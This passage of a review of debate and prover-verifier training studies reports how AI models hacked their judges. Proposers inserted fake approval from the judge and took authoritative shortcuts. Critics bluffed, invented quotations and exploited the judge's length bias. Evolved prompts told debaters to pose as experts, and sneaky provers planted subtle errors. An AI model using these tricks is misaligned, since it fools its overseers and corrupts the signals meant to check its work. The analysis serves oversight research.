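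The judge must also favour correct answers over incorrect ones to the same problem, because the algorithm compares answers within each problem. Suppose a judge accepts every solution to an easy problem and none to a hard one. Since more solutions to the easy problem are correct, the judge would seem to favour correct solutions overall, but the proposer would learn nothing.

A more serious danger is that the judge's errors depend on something the proposer controls. If the proposer discovers a style of wrong solution that the judge accepts 60% of the time, that style receives twice as much reward as a correct solution, and training will favour it even though ordinary solutions still have a $J$ of 0.20. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct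 checker. In Wells and colleagues' debates, the critic caused most of the errors, and the proposer could not gain reward from them.

### A frozen judge at Google DeepMind

In an August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They used half of the problems for training and half for testing. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It got about 66% of the problems right when it solved them itself. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

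The proposer and the critic were the same model with different prompts. Each could reason privately at any length before writing a visible response. The proposer's reward, $r$, was the share of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critic received $1 - r$. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques, but not solutions, to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far it went over.

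To train both roles at once, the algorithm picks one turn of the debate at random, so about half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic. It generates everything before that turn once, then generates several versions of the turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update. If it is the critic's turn, the model learns which of several critiques of the same solution did best.

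Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In terms of the earlier $J$, it equals

$$\text{MCC} = J \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}},$$

where $p$ is again the share of wrong solutions and $q$ is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. For the judge in the earlier example, $J$ is 0.20, $p$ is 0.20 and $q$ is 0.26, so the MCC is about 0.18. It is positive whenever the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, so it picks up the useful signal that the judge's 42% accuracy hides. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in MCC during training.

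### Two points at the peak, and no collapse afterwards

With the judge alone, the proposer's reward kept rising throughout training, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily. The judge must have become easier to convince, because a less accurate proposer would have earned less reward if the judge had kept accepting the same share of correct solutions and the same share of wrong ones.

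With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The peaks on held-out problems were as follows.

| Training | Runs | Peak proposer accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The share of the gap between the judge alone and RLVR that debate recovered is

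$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45.$$

This figure is imprecise because small errors in any of the three accuracies change it a lot. Debate would have recovered 23% of the gap if its true peak were at the lower end of its interval, or 66% if RLVR's true peak were instead at the lower end of its own interval. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because Kenton and colleagues counted several solutions to the same problem as independent, although the problem's difficulty affects all of them. They acknowledge that this makes them overconfident in estimating a 99.9% chance that debate beats the judge alone.

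Finding the peak in each run also requires measuring accuracy, which takes labels. Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a later decline more important than the two extra points, because a developer without labels wouldn't know when to stop, and with the judge alone, accuracy fell when training continued past the peak.

A difference in training settings between the runs complicates this result. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of four, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning could delay judge hacking as well as improvement, but it less obviously explains the higher peak.

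Rewards in self-play can also stay level while both players keep adapting to each other. Kenton and colleagues tested for this by pairing proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there were no clear signs of the cycling between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018.

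### What the proposer learned with and without a critic

Without a critic, the proposer learned to include fake comments in its solutions from the judge or from an opponent who approved of the answer. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

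One published solution deals with a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order, the secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Any subset of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, and letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k + 2$ possibilities for letter 9, so the total is 704. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next and counted only $2^7 = 128$ orders. It filled its solution with imagined approval from the judge and critic, and the real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

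A critic trained alongside the proposer made such mistakes riskier. In another published debate, the proposer had to minimize an expression and got about 15.86. Its method required three positive numbers with a particular sum. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that no such numbers exist, because the equation they would have to satisfy has only one real solution. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the proposer. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough that a judge checking only whether the answer looked plausible would have had little reason to doubt it.

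Critics learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems. These quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority. Critics often conceded that a solution was correct early in training but rarely did by the end, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, because they received no reward for doing so.

Kenton and colleagues also tried other ways of protecting the judge. Showing it two solutions and asking which was better led to faster judge hacking than the single-solution baseline. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and eventually made hacking worse. In preliminary tests, using critics that were not trained worked no better than using no critic.

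This last result seems to conflict with the selection experiments of Gould and colleagues, in which an ordinary critic improved proposer accuracy and selecting the strongest critiques produced no measurable further gain. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. A proposer choosing among ten solutions can adapt little to a fixed critic, whereas one that trains for many steps can learn what that critic misses. The fixed critics in the DeepMind tests were also different models from the proposer, which could have affected the result.

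### Weaker judges and an extra rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to under 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely on the debate. The proposer hacked this judge very quickly when there was no critic. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. The three setups ranked in the same order on accuracy.

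With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's without a rebuttal, but it fell at about the same rate, and the proposer became almost as accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. This fits the earlier equation, in which a small but lasting advantage for correct answers is enough to sustain learning. The rebuttal brought no benefit with the normal judge, because one critique already kept that judge reliable.

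The speeches did not become more honest. Against the weakened judge, critics bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Proposers responded with capital letters and counter-accusations. But the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, perhaps because it could no longer simply accept the last thing it had read.

### Players told to mislead

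In another test, Kenton and colleagues prompted the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Accuracy started far lower than with the normal prompt, but training on verdicts raised it to about the same peak, with or without a critic. Early in training, the proposer sometimes revealed in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. By the end, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems. They think this was the easier way to win.

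With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to make the judge reach the wrong verdict. The proposer's peak accuracy barely fell, but the judge became less reliable, and the critic kept inventing errors throughout training. Training did not correct this because, when the solution is correct, the critic's prompt and reward both favour a false attack. When the solution is wrong, the prompt requires the critic to defend it, but doing so loses the debate, so training discourages it.

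Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test. A model that follows a misleading prompt has no goal of its own to protect and can drop the behaviour as soon as training stops rewarding it. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change.

### A reward that carries over too easily

With RLVR, the model got much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. This gap was smaller with either kind of verdict reward. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the gap widened a lot with RLVR but only a little with the judge alone.

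A small gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on new ones may be a sign of judge hacking here, although it usually suggests that a model has learned something general. A trick that fools the judge on one problem is likely to work on the next, whereas a mathematical technique may not. Kenton and colleagues propose this explanation but say they do not yet understand the result. If they are right, a few problems on which the judge can be fooled could spoil a model's behaviour on many others, and developers couldn't detect the hacking by checking the reward on new problems, because it would be high there too.

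### Judge hacking as the default

All these debate results depended on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, critiques kept getting longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and proposer accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards length, and the critic had learned to exploit this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

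They attribute part of the problem to the order of the speeches. The critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer must write a solution that will withstand any attack the critic chooses. This is partly intended, because a correct solution should hold up under determined criticism. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie as long as the proposer's first answer improves, since that is the only part of the debate they would deploy. But they admit that the critics they trained relied on capital letters and demands for a verdict more than this ideal suggests.

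A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so word limits might stop the critic from exposing the flaws that the judge most needs help to see. Performance was similar at 50, 100 and 150 words, so the limits caused no obvious harm on these problems, but they might on longer and less clear-cut tasks. Developers would also have to find the right limit without using labels to check whether a critic had begun to hack the judge.

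### Why the two studies came out differently

Both studies found that a critic improved the proposer's answers. The judge deteriorated in Wells and colleagues' debates but stayed reliable for most of training in DeepMind's.

Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules of their game. The critic always gains from a rejection, has no reason to be honest and speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is groundless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Yet the critic in the main DeepMind experiment also gained only from rejections and spoke last. So those rules alone can't be enough to ruin the judge, though they may do so when the critic has enough freedom or the judge is weak enough.

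Kenton and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting each piece of writing, including its private reasoning, to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

Easy problems plausibly encourage groundless critiques because they give the critic few real errors to practise on and a strong incentive to invent some. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that wins only when it finds a real error can earn at most 5% of the available reward, and it can get the rest only by attacking correct work. If 70% are correct, honest criticism can earn up to 30%.

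The word limits could explain just as much. A critic with 768 tokens can write several hundred words, well above the DeepMind limit, and the DeepMind critics also overwhelmed their judge when they had no length limit. The judges differed too. Llama 3.1 8B was far smaller than the debaters it judged, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began at about the same level as the model in training. In both studies, a stronger judge deteriorated more slowly.

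The two teams also measured the judge differently. Wells and colleagues reported accuracy, which can fall to 42% while correct answers still receive more reward than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues reported the Matthews correlation coefficient, which would stay positive in that case. Whether correct answers still received more reward may also explain why proposer accuracy kept rising despite groundless critiques in one study, while such critiques accompanied a collapse in the other. If the Llama judge still rejected wrong solutions more often than correct ones, its verdicts remained useful for training. When a critic wins on almost every problem, correct and wrong solutions receive nearly the same verdicts, so the proposer has little to learn from.

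Both teams compared a stronger judge with a weaker one, and Kenton and colleagues also ran debates with and without word limits. Neither team reported varying the difficulty of the problems, and Wells and colleagues did not report trying shorter critiques. Training the Qwen debaters with a 100-word limit on critiques, or the Gemini debaters on problems they could already solve, would show whether critique length or problem difficulty matters more.

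## The same debates optimised for persuasion and for truth

The RLVR runs in the mathematics studies involved no debate. Two other experiments kept the judged argument but changed what was rewarded. Reedi and colleagues changed the reward for both debaters, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) changed it only for the critic.

### Evolving the debaters' instructions

Reedi and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm they call DebateQD to search for better prompts without changing their models' weights. QD stands for quality-diversity, a kind of search that keeps the best members of several groups so that one successful style can't replace all the others. Their seven groups were rationality, social proof, authority, sympathy, emotional appeal, deception and deliberately inept persuasion. Each started with five short strategies, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" for rationality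 and "You invent data" for deception.

One generation went as follows:

1. A tournament paired strategies with similar ratings. Both debaters read a QuALITY story and received the same instructions apart from their side and their strategy.
2. Each pair met four times on a question, so that each strategy defended the right and the wrong answer, and spoke both first and second.
3. A judge who had not seen the story chose between the two answers, and the researchers recorded its probabilities.
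4. The algorithm dropped the lower-rated half of each group. In the inept group it dropped the higher-rated half, to keep a supply of bad strategies for comparison.
5. A language model wrote new strategies modelled on the survivors.

The researchers ran 20 generations, with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters in every role. They used 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions for the search and the same number of new questions for testing.

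Unlike a speech chosen by best-of-N, an evolved strategy goes into every debate, so it can carry a general trick for swaying the judge, though it can't give the model an ability it lacks. The search made debaters more persuasive. Excluding the inept group, evolved strategies had an average Elo rating of 544, compared with 412 for strategies that a model wrote from examples without selection. That lead corresponds to winning about 68% of debates.

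### Two scores from the same debates

Each strategy has an Elo rating for persuasion, and the usual formula uses the difference between two strategies' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

For truth, strategies $i$ and $j$ form a team with a single rating $T_{ij}$, and each question $k$ has a difficulty $Q_k$. The predicted chance that the judge picks the correct answer is

$$E_T = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(Q_k - T_{ij})/400}}.$$

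The researchers fitted both kinds of rating by minimising the squared difference between these predictions and the results.

Suppose strategies A and B meet twice on one question. When A defends the true answer, the judge gives A 0.8. When A defends the false answer, the judge gives A 0.4 and the true answer 0.6. A's average is 0.6, so A is more persuasive than B. The true answer's average is 0.7, which is the score for truth of A and B as a team. In the toy model, persuasion ranks strategies by their general skill $s$, and truth ranks teams by $d$, the advantage of being right.

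### Smaller gaps under persuasion

Reedi and colleagues took the 15 highest-rated strategies or teams from each run and compared their performance on training and test questions. The table gives training performance minus test performance, in percentage points.

| Model and objective | 3 questions | 5 questions | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, persuasion | −2.27 | −2.77 | −1.08 | −0.37 |
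| 7B, truth | 11.67 | 4.67 | 4.75 | 0.22 |
| 32B, persuasion | 1.52 | −1.92 | 0.04 | −0.29 |
| 32B, truth | 3.33 | 0.00 | 2.45 | −1.90 |
| 72B, persuasion | −7.11 | −2.27 | −0.71 | −0.41 |
| 72B, truth | 2.59 | −6.00 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

The figure was lower for persuasion in 10 of the 12 conditions. The largest difference, 13.94 points, came from the smallest model with three questions. Reedi's bachelor's thesis on the same experiment, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, reports that 8 of the 12 differences are statistically significant.

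Optimising for truth often produced higher accuracy on the training questions, but optimising for persuasion often matched or beat it on the test questions. Reedi and colleagues published these accuracies as charts and gave exact figures only for the gaps between training and test accuracy. The accuracies matter more than the gaps, because a strategy that scores 70% in training and 65% on new questions is better than one that scores 55% on both, even though its gap is larger. In the DeepMind mathematics runs, RLVR had the largest gap but also the highest accuracy on new problems.

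### Luck in a small set of questions

Reedi and colleagues explain the result by incentives. They argue that a model rewarded for truth only needs to output the correct answer and has little reason to elaborate, while a model rewarded for persuasion must construct arguments and anticipate replies. This explanation fits RLVR better than their own experiment, because their debaters had to defend an assigned side under both objectives, and the evolved strategies were general advice that couldn't include memorised answers.

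Selection by luck could produce the same pattern. Suppose every team's true accuracy is 60%, but chance gives their scores on three training questions a standard deviation of 8 points. The best sixth of the teams would average about 72% on those questions and 60% on new ones, a gap of 12 points. Optimising for persuasion does not select teams for their accuracy on the training questions, so it would not inflate that accuracy in the same way. With 100 questions, chance differences shrink almost sixfold and the gap falls to about 2 points. The 7B model's truth gap falls like this, from 11.67 to 0.22, but the 72B model's does not.

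The confidence intervals give little protection against this. The researchers calculated them by resampling the 15 strategies or teams, not the questions, so the intervals don't account for chance differences in which three or five questions were selected.

The two gaps may also not measure the same thing. Reedi defines the gap as a difference in accuracy, but then describes an evaluation that measured persuasion by win rate and truth by accuracy. If the 15 persuasive strategies debated only each other, their average win rate would be 50% on any set of questions, because every win is another strategy's loss. The average gap would then be zero whatever the strategies had learned. Most of the published persuasion gaps are small but not exactly zero, so this cannot be the full explanation.

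### More than the objective changed

Two things besides the scoring rule differed between the persuasion and truth versions, although Reedi and colleagues describe the scoring rule as the only change. Strategies were selected individually for persuasion but in pairs for truth, so a good strategy could be dropped because of a bad partner. The instructions for writing new strategies also differed. For persuasion, the model had to write one that was "as persuasive as possible", and for truth, a pair that would make the debate more truth-seeking. In the answer template for persuasion, the model also had to give reasons why the prompts would "achieve the most truthful answer possible". This requirement looks like a leftover from the truth version and could have made the persuasive strategies more honest.

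Rewarding both debaters for a true verdict could have taught the one with the false answer to lose on purpose. That habit should carry over easily to new questions and give truth optimisation a clear lead on them. No such lead appeared, which suggests that the debaters had not learned the habit or that the judge did not respond to it.

Within the persuasion runs, strategies with higher Elo ratings also led to higher judge accuracy on test questions, with a correlation of 0.89 for the 7B model and ten questions. The calculation covered all seven groups, including one that the algorithm was designed to keep weak. A cluster of very weak strategies can produce a high correlation even if the good strategies hardly differ.

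The content of the winning strategies is less reassuring. In a run with the 7B model and 100 questions, rationality led for most of the search, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. The evolved deceptive strategies were instructions to pose as the leading expert and claim that other experts overwhelmingly agreed. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception, and propose combining it with truth labels.

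The experiment therefore gives tentative evidence that, on a reading test with an unseen story, selecting prompts for persuasion reduces accuracy only slightly compared with selecting them on labels. It did not test the effect of thousands of weight updates. The judge was also no weaker than the debaters, apart from not having the story.

### Three ways to pay a critic

Kenton and colleagues made a narrower change. In their main debate runs, the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early, and they wanted to know whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability. They used a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash as the proposer, which wrote the solutions, and trained only the critic on correctness labels. In one experiment, B-judge, the critic earned a reward when its own assessment of the solution was correct. In the other, B-convince, it earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict.

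The table compares these rewards with the one in the main debate runs, where the critic earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. It assumes a single judge vote and a reward of 1 or 0.

| Solution | Judge | Reward for rejection | Reward for a true assessment (B-judge) | Reward for a true verdict (B-convince) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | 0 | 1 if the critic called it correct | 1 |
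| Correct | Rejects | 1 | 1 if the critic called it correct | 0 |
| Incorrect | Accepts | 0 | 1 if the critic called it incorrect | 0 |
| Incorrect | Rejects | 1 | 1 if the critic called it incorrect | 1 |

When a solution is incorrect, a critic has the same incentive whether it is rewarded for rejection or for a true verdict. The incentives differ only when the solution is correct, because rewarding rejection then encourages a false attack, while rewarding a true verdict encourages honest support. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, using the correctness label reverses the critic's incentive in three quarters of debates.

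Rewarding a critic for a correct assessment is ordinary classifier training and doesn't involve the judge. A critic that writes only "incorrect" gets the same reward as one that locates the error and explains it, so this reward can teach a model to recognise mistakes without teaching it to show them to anyone. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for a model that checks the work of coding agents, giving +1 when its yes-or-no judgement agrees with automated tests of the code and −1 when it doesn't.

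### Recognising errors without convincing the judge

The critic learned to tell good solutions from bad ones reasonably well, including on problems outside its training set, so lack of ability does not explain why its reward had levelled off in the main runs. When it had to bring the judge to the true verdict, its reward rose, but only slowly.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too stubborn, faults that would call for different remedies, and leave the question to later work. A noisy judge gives different verdicts on the same debate, which makes the effect of a better critique hard to detect. If a good critique raises the chance of a true verdict from 50% to 60%, telling good critiques from poor ones with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors) takes about 200 votes on each kind. The main runs used eight votes per critique, so this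 would take 25 good critiques and 25 poor ones. By contrast, a reward for the critic's own assessment distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one immediately.

More votes would not help if the judge based its verdict only on the solution, whatever the critic wrote. All critiques of that solution would then earn the same reward, so the algorithm would have nothing to learn from. Researchers could distinguish this fault from inconsistent verdicts by asking the judge to rule repeatedly on one critique, then on different critiques of the same solution.

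The judge could be persuaded in some cases, since critics without a word limit had led it to reject nearly every solution. But that was an easier task, because a critic rewarded for rejection always argues against the solution, whereas one rewarded for accurate verdicts must support correct solutions and refute wrong ones. The judge also had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. When a critic exposes a flawed step, the answer may still be right by accident, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself before it can rule. Kenton and colleagues think this removes part of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that checking one disputed step should be enough.

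The reward for true verdicts also reduces what a critic gains from tricks, which could slow learning further. If emphatic language moves the judge 20 percentage points towards whatever the critic claims, a critic rewarded for rejection gains 0.20 by using it to attack any solution. A critic rewarded for true verdicts gains 0.20 when its claim is right and loses 0.20 when it is wrong, so if it is right 70% of the time, it gains only 0.08 on average.

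Kenton and colleagues warn that the critic's rewards are not directly comparable with each other or with those of the main experiment, because the critic's task and opponent differ in each case. The three rewards start from different baselines, so equal rises in them would not mean equal progress. If 75% of solutions are correct, a critic rewarded for the accuracy of its own assessments scores 0.75 by approving everything. A critic rewarded for correct verdicts from the judge scores the judge's unaided accuracy even if it writes nothing useful. A critic rewarded for rejection starts with the share of solutions that the judge would have rejected anyway.

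Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps a judge only when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does, and they call critic training a natural next step. The B-judge run suggests that training on labels can improve classification, but the B-convince run suggests that this improvement doesn't automatically help the judge. Neither run could show whether a critic trained on labels would produce a better proposer, because the proposer never changed.

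### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A clean test would start every run from the same model and use the same questions, frozen judge and debate rules. In reading-comprehension debates like those of Reedi and colleagues, each strategy could be scored individually for both persuasion and truth. Its persuasion score would be its win rate against other strategies, and its truth score would be the judge's accuracy when the strategy debates a copy of itself. One neutral instruction would then be enough to write new strategies for both objectives.

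For mathematics, four kinds of run would separate most of the explanations.

| Run | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
| Labels for the critic | Judge accepts | Judge reaches the true verdict |
| Labels for the proposer | Answer is correct | No critic |
| Faulty labels | Correctness label, with random errors | No critic |

The two runs with critics differ only in whether the critic can gain from a false attack. In the run with faulty labels, researchers would randomly flip the labels of correct and incorrect solutions, matching the judge's error rate on each kind in the verdict-only run. A proposer can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors but not random ones. If the faulty labels trained a better proposer than the verdicts did, the pattern of the judge's errors, and not just their number, would be harming training.

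Training each run for the same number of steps would not make the runs comparable. In the DeepMind debates, the proposer trained more slowly than in the other runs, and every debate required a critique and eight judge votes, which RLVR doesn't need. Researchers could match total compute in one comparison and the number of proposer updates in another. Each kind of run would also need the same number of trial runs for choosing prompts, learning rates and word limits. Debate collapsed without a word limit, and a badly tuned alternative might also fail for reasons that tuning could fix.

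Every run would need several random seeds and the same measurements, most importantly proposer accuracy on new problems. The test set would have to be large, because debate's advantage over the judge alone at DeepMind was about two points. Detecting a difference that size near 75% accuracy takes roughly 3,750 problems per model if the models answer different problems, or fewer if they answer the same ones.

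## Training provers and critics on correctness labels

A prover-verifier game trains a model to argue, with correctness labels supplying part of the training signal. The prover writes an argument or a solution, and the verifier, a judge that is also trained, decides whether to accept it. The verifier sees one side at a time, so the format is closer to consultancy than to debate.

### A verifier that learns from labels

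Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. For a question $x$ with true answer $y$, the prover sends a message $z$ in support of an answer $y'$, which is the same for every question and so is often wrong. If $p_v(a \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the verifier gives to answer $a$, the losses that the two models minimise are

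$$L_{\text{verifier}} = -\log p_v(y \mid x, z), \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = -\log p_v(y' \mid x, z).$$

Only the verifier is trained on correctness labels. The prover is trained on a form of verdict reward, so the setup resembles Anthropic's 2023 debate run, but with one debater instead of two.

Whether the game works depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first and half of its claims are true. If its messages are uninformative, the verifier gives every claim a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is 0.69 on every claim. If its messages lead the verifier to give true claims 0.9 and false ones 0.1, the prover's average loss rises to 1.20. The prover therefore does best by being uninformative, an outcome that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

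A verifier that commits to a rule first, before seeing the question, has to choose one that will withstand whatever the prover does next. Anil and colleagues prove that if a reliable rule exists, the equilibria of this version are exactly the reliable ones. In these equilibria, some message will get the verifier to accept any true claim, and no message will get it to accept a false one. The fixed judges in the debate experiments also committed first, but nobody had chosen their rules to withstand trained debaters.

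Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images, each containing a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could process only part of an image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover, or the messages, to fool it. The verifier still rejected about 99% or more of false claims. For comparison, they trained another verifier with a prover rewarded for steering it to the true answer. That verifier accepted every false claim once the prover was optimised to fool it. Rewarding both sides for a correct verdict had produced high accuracy in training but no resistance to deception, and cooperative label reward in debate carries the same risk.

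### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models at OpenAI. Their prover solved grade-school mathematics problems and chose its own answers. The verifier in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using labelled solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds.
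2. The prover also starts from its original weights. A prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky, with equal probability.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once becomes a labelled example of a wrong solution.

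Write $h$ and $s$ for a helpful and a sneaky solution, $v$ for the verifier's score between 0 and 1, and $c$ for the correctness label, which is 1 or 0. The verifier's classification loss is

$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x,h), c(x,h))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x,s), c(x,s))\big],$$

where $\ell$ is smallest when the score equals the label. Suppose $\ell$ is the usual log loss, and the verifier gives 0.9 to a correct helpful solution and 0.7 to an incorrect sneaky one. The losses are 0.11 and 1.20, so most of the pressure on the verifier comes from the solution that fooled it. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem, which made little difference in early tests.

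### The reward rule, with numbers

Let $q$ be 1 if a solution fulfils the prover's role and 0 if it does not. A correct solution fulfils the helpful role and an incorrect one fulfils the sneaky role. The theory requires a reward $r(v, q)$ such that

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

A solution that fulfils the role therefore always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, no matter how convincing the second one is. Among solutions that fulfil the role, more convincing ones get higher rewards.

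In one of the published problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. Sneaky provers answered 36 in one round and 75 in a later one. The table compares two of the rewards that Kirchner and colleagues tried, using invented verifier scores for four solutions.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Helpful, gated | Sneaky, gated | Helpful, relative | Sneaky, relative |
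|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, clear steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | −2 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 45, muddled steps | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 75, one subtle error | 0.7 | −2 | 0.7 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 36, obvious error | 0.2 | −2 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |

A plain verdict reward would equal the verifier's score, so the wrong answer 75 would get a higher reward than the muddled but correct 45. The gated reward prevents this by giving the score if the solution fulfils the prover's role and −2 otherwise.

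The relative reward subtracts the average score, here 0.55. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if it fulfils the role and loses the difference if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1, whether or not it is correct. This breaks the theoretical rule, since a helpful prover now does better with the convincing wrong answer (−0.15) than with the muddled right one (−1). The average helpful reward is −0.45, so an algorithm that compares each reward with the average would make the convincing wrong answer, 75, somewhat more likely, though the clear solution that gives 45 would gain more.

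Yet the relative reward worked better. Under the gated reward, helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart by style throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. Under the relative reward, even a classifier trained to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones did little better than chance by the last round. The researchers did not tune both versions equally, so the gated reward may be better than it looked.

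### Correct answers that people struggled to check

Kirchner and colleagues compared the game with training on correctness alone. The correctness-only model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected about 16,000 judgements. They reported that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Some of these may not have been errors, because the researchers asked people whether the whole solution was valid, while the correctness label depended only on the final answer. A person who rejected a solution with nonsensical steps but a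 right answer would count as mistaken.

The helpful prover from the game did better on this measure. By the end of training, people judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and its own accuracy had risen about half as much as with correctness-only training. People could judge the solutions this well even though none had taken part in the training, which used a small model's ability to check solutions as a stand-in for a person's.

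The verifier worked as a stand-in only within a range of sizes. When it was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced gibberish. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as the cause in either case.

They also tried verdict reward in the same set-up. The prover had no assigned role and was rewarded with the verifier's score, while the verifier still trained on labels between rounds. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%. This generally took longer in later rounds, and with some medium-sized verifiers the prover's accuracy eventually stayed above 20% for 8,000 training steps. As in Anthropic's run, training only the judge on labels gave some protection against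 judge hacking under verdict reward, this time on easy mathematics. Human checkers showed no clear improvement with these solutions, but this was a pilot study of ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have distorted the result.

### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model gives up to keep its solutions checkable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the prover-verifier game reached about 60% accuracy, while training on correctness alone reached about 80%.

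This drawback may arise partly because the prover works out the answer in the same text that the verifier reads, so pressure to write simply can interfere with solving the problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a separate model to rewrite the solution, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver on correctness alone. They then trained a translator to turn the solver's work into an explanation with the same answer, in a game against a verifier and a sneaky translator that defended wrong answers.

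| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

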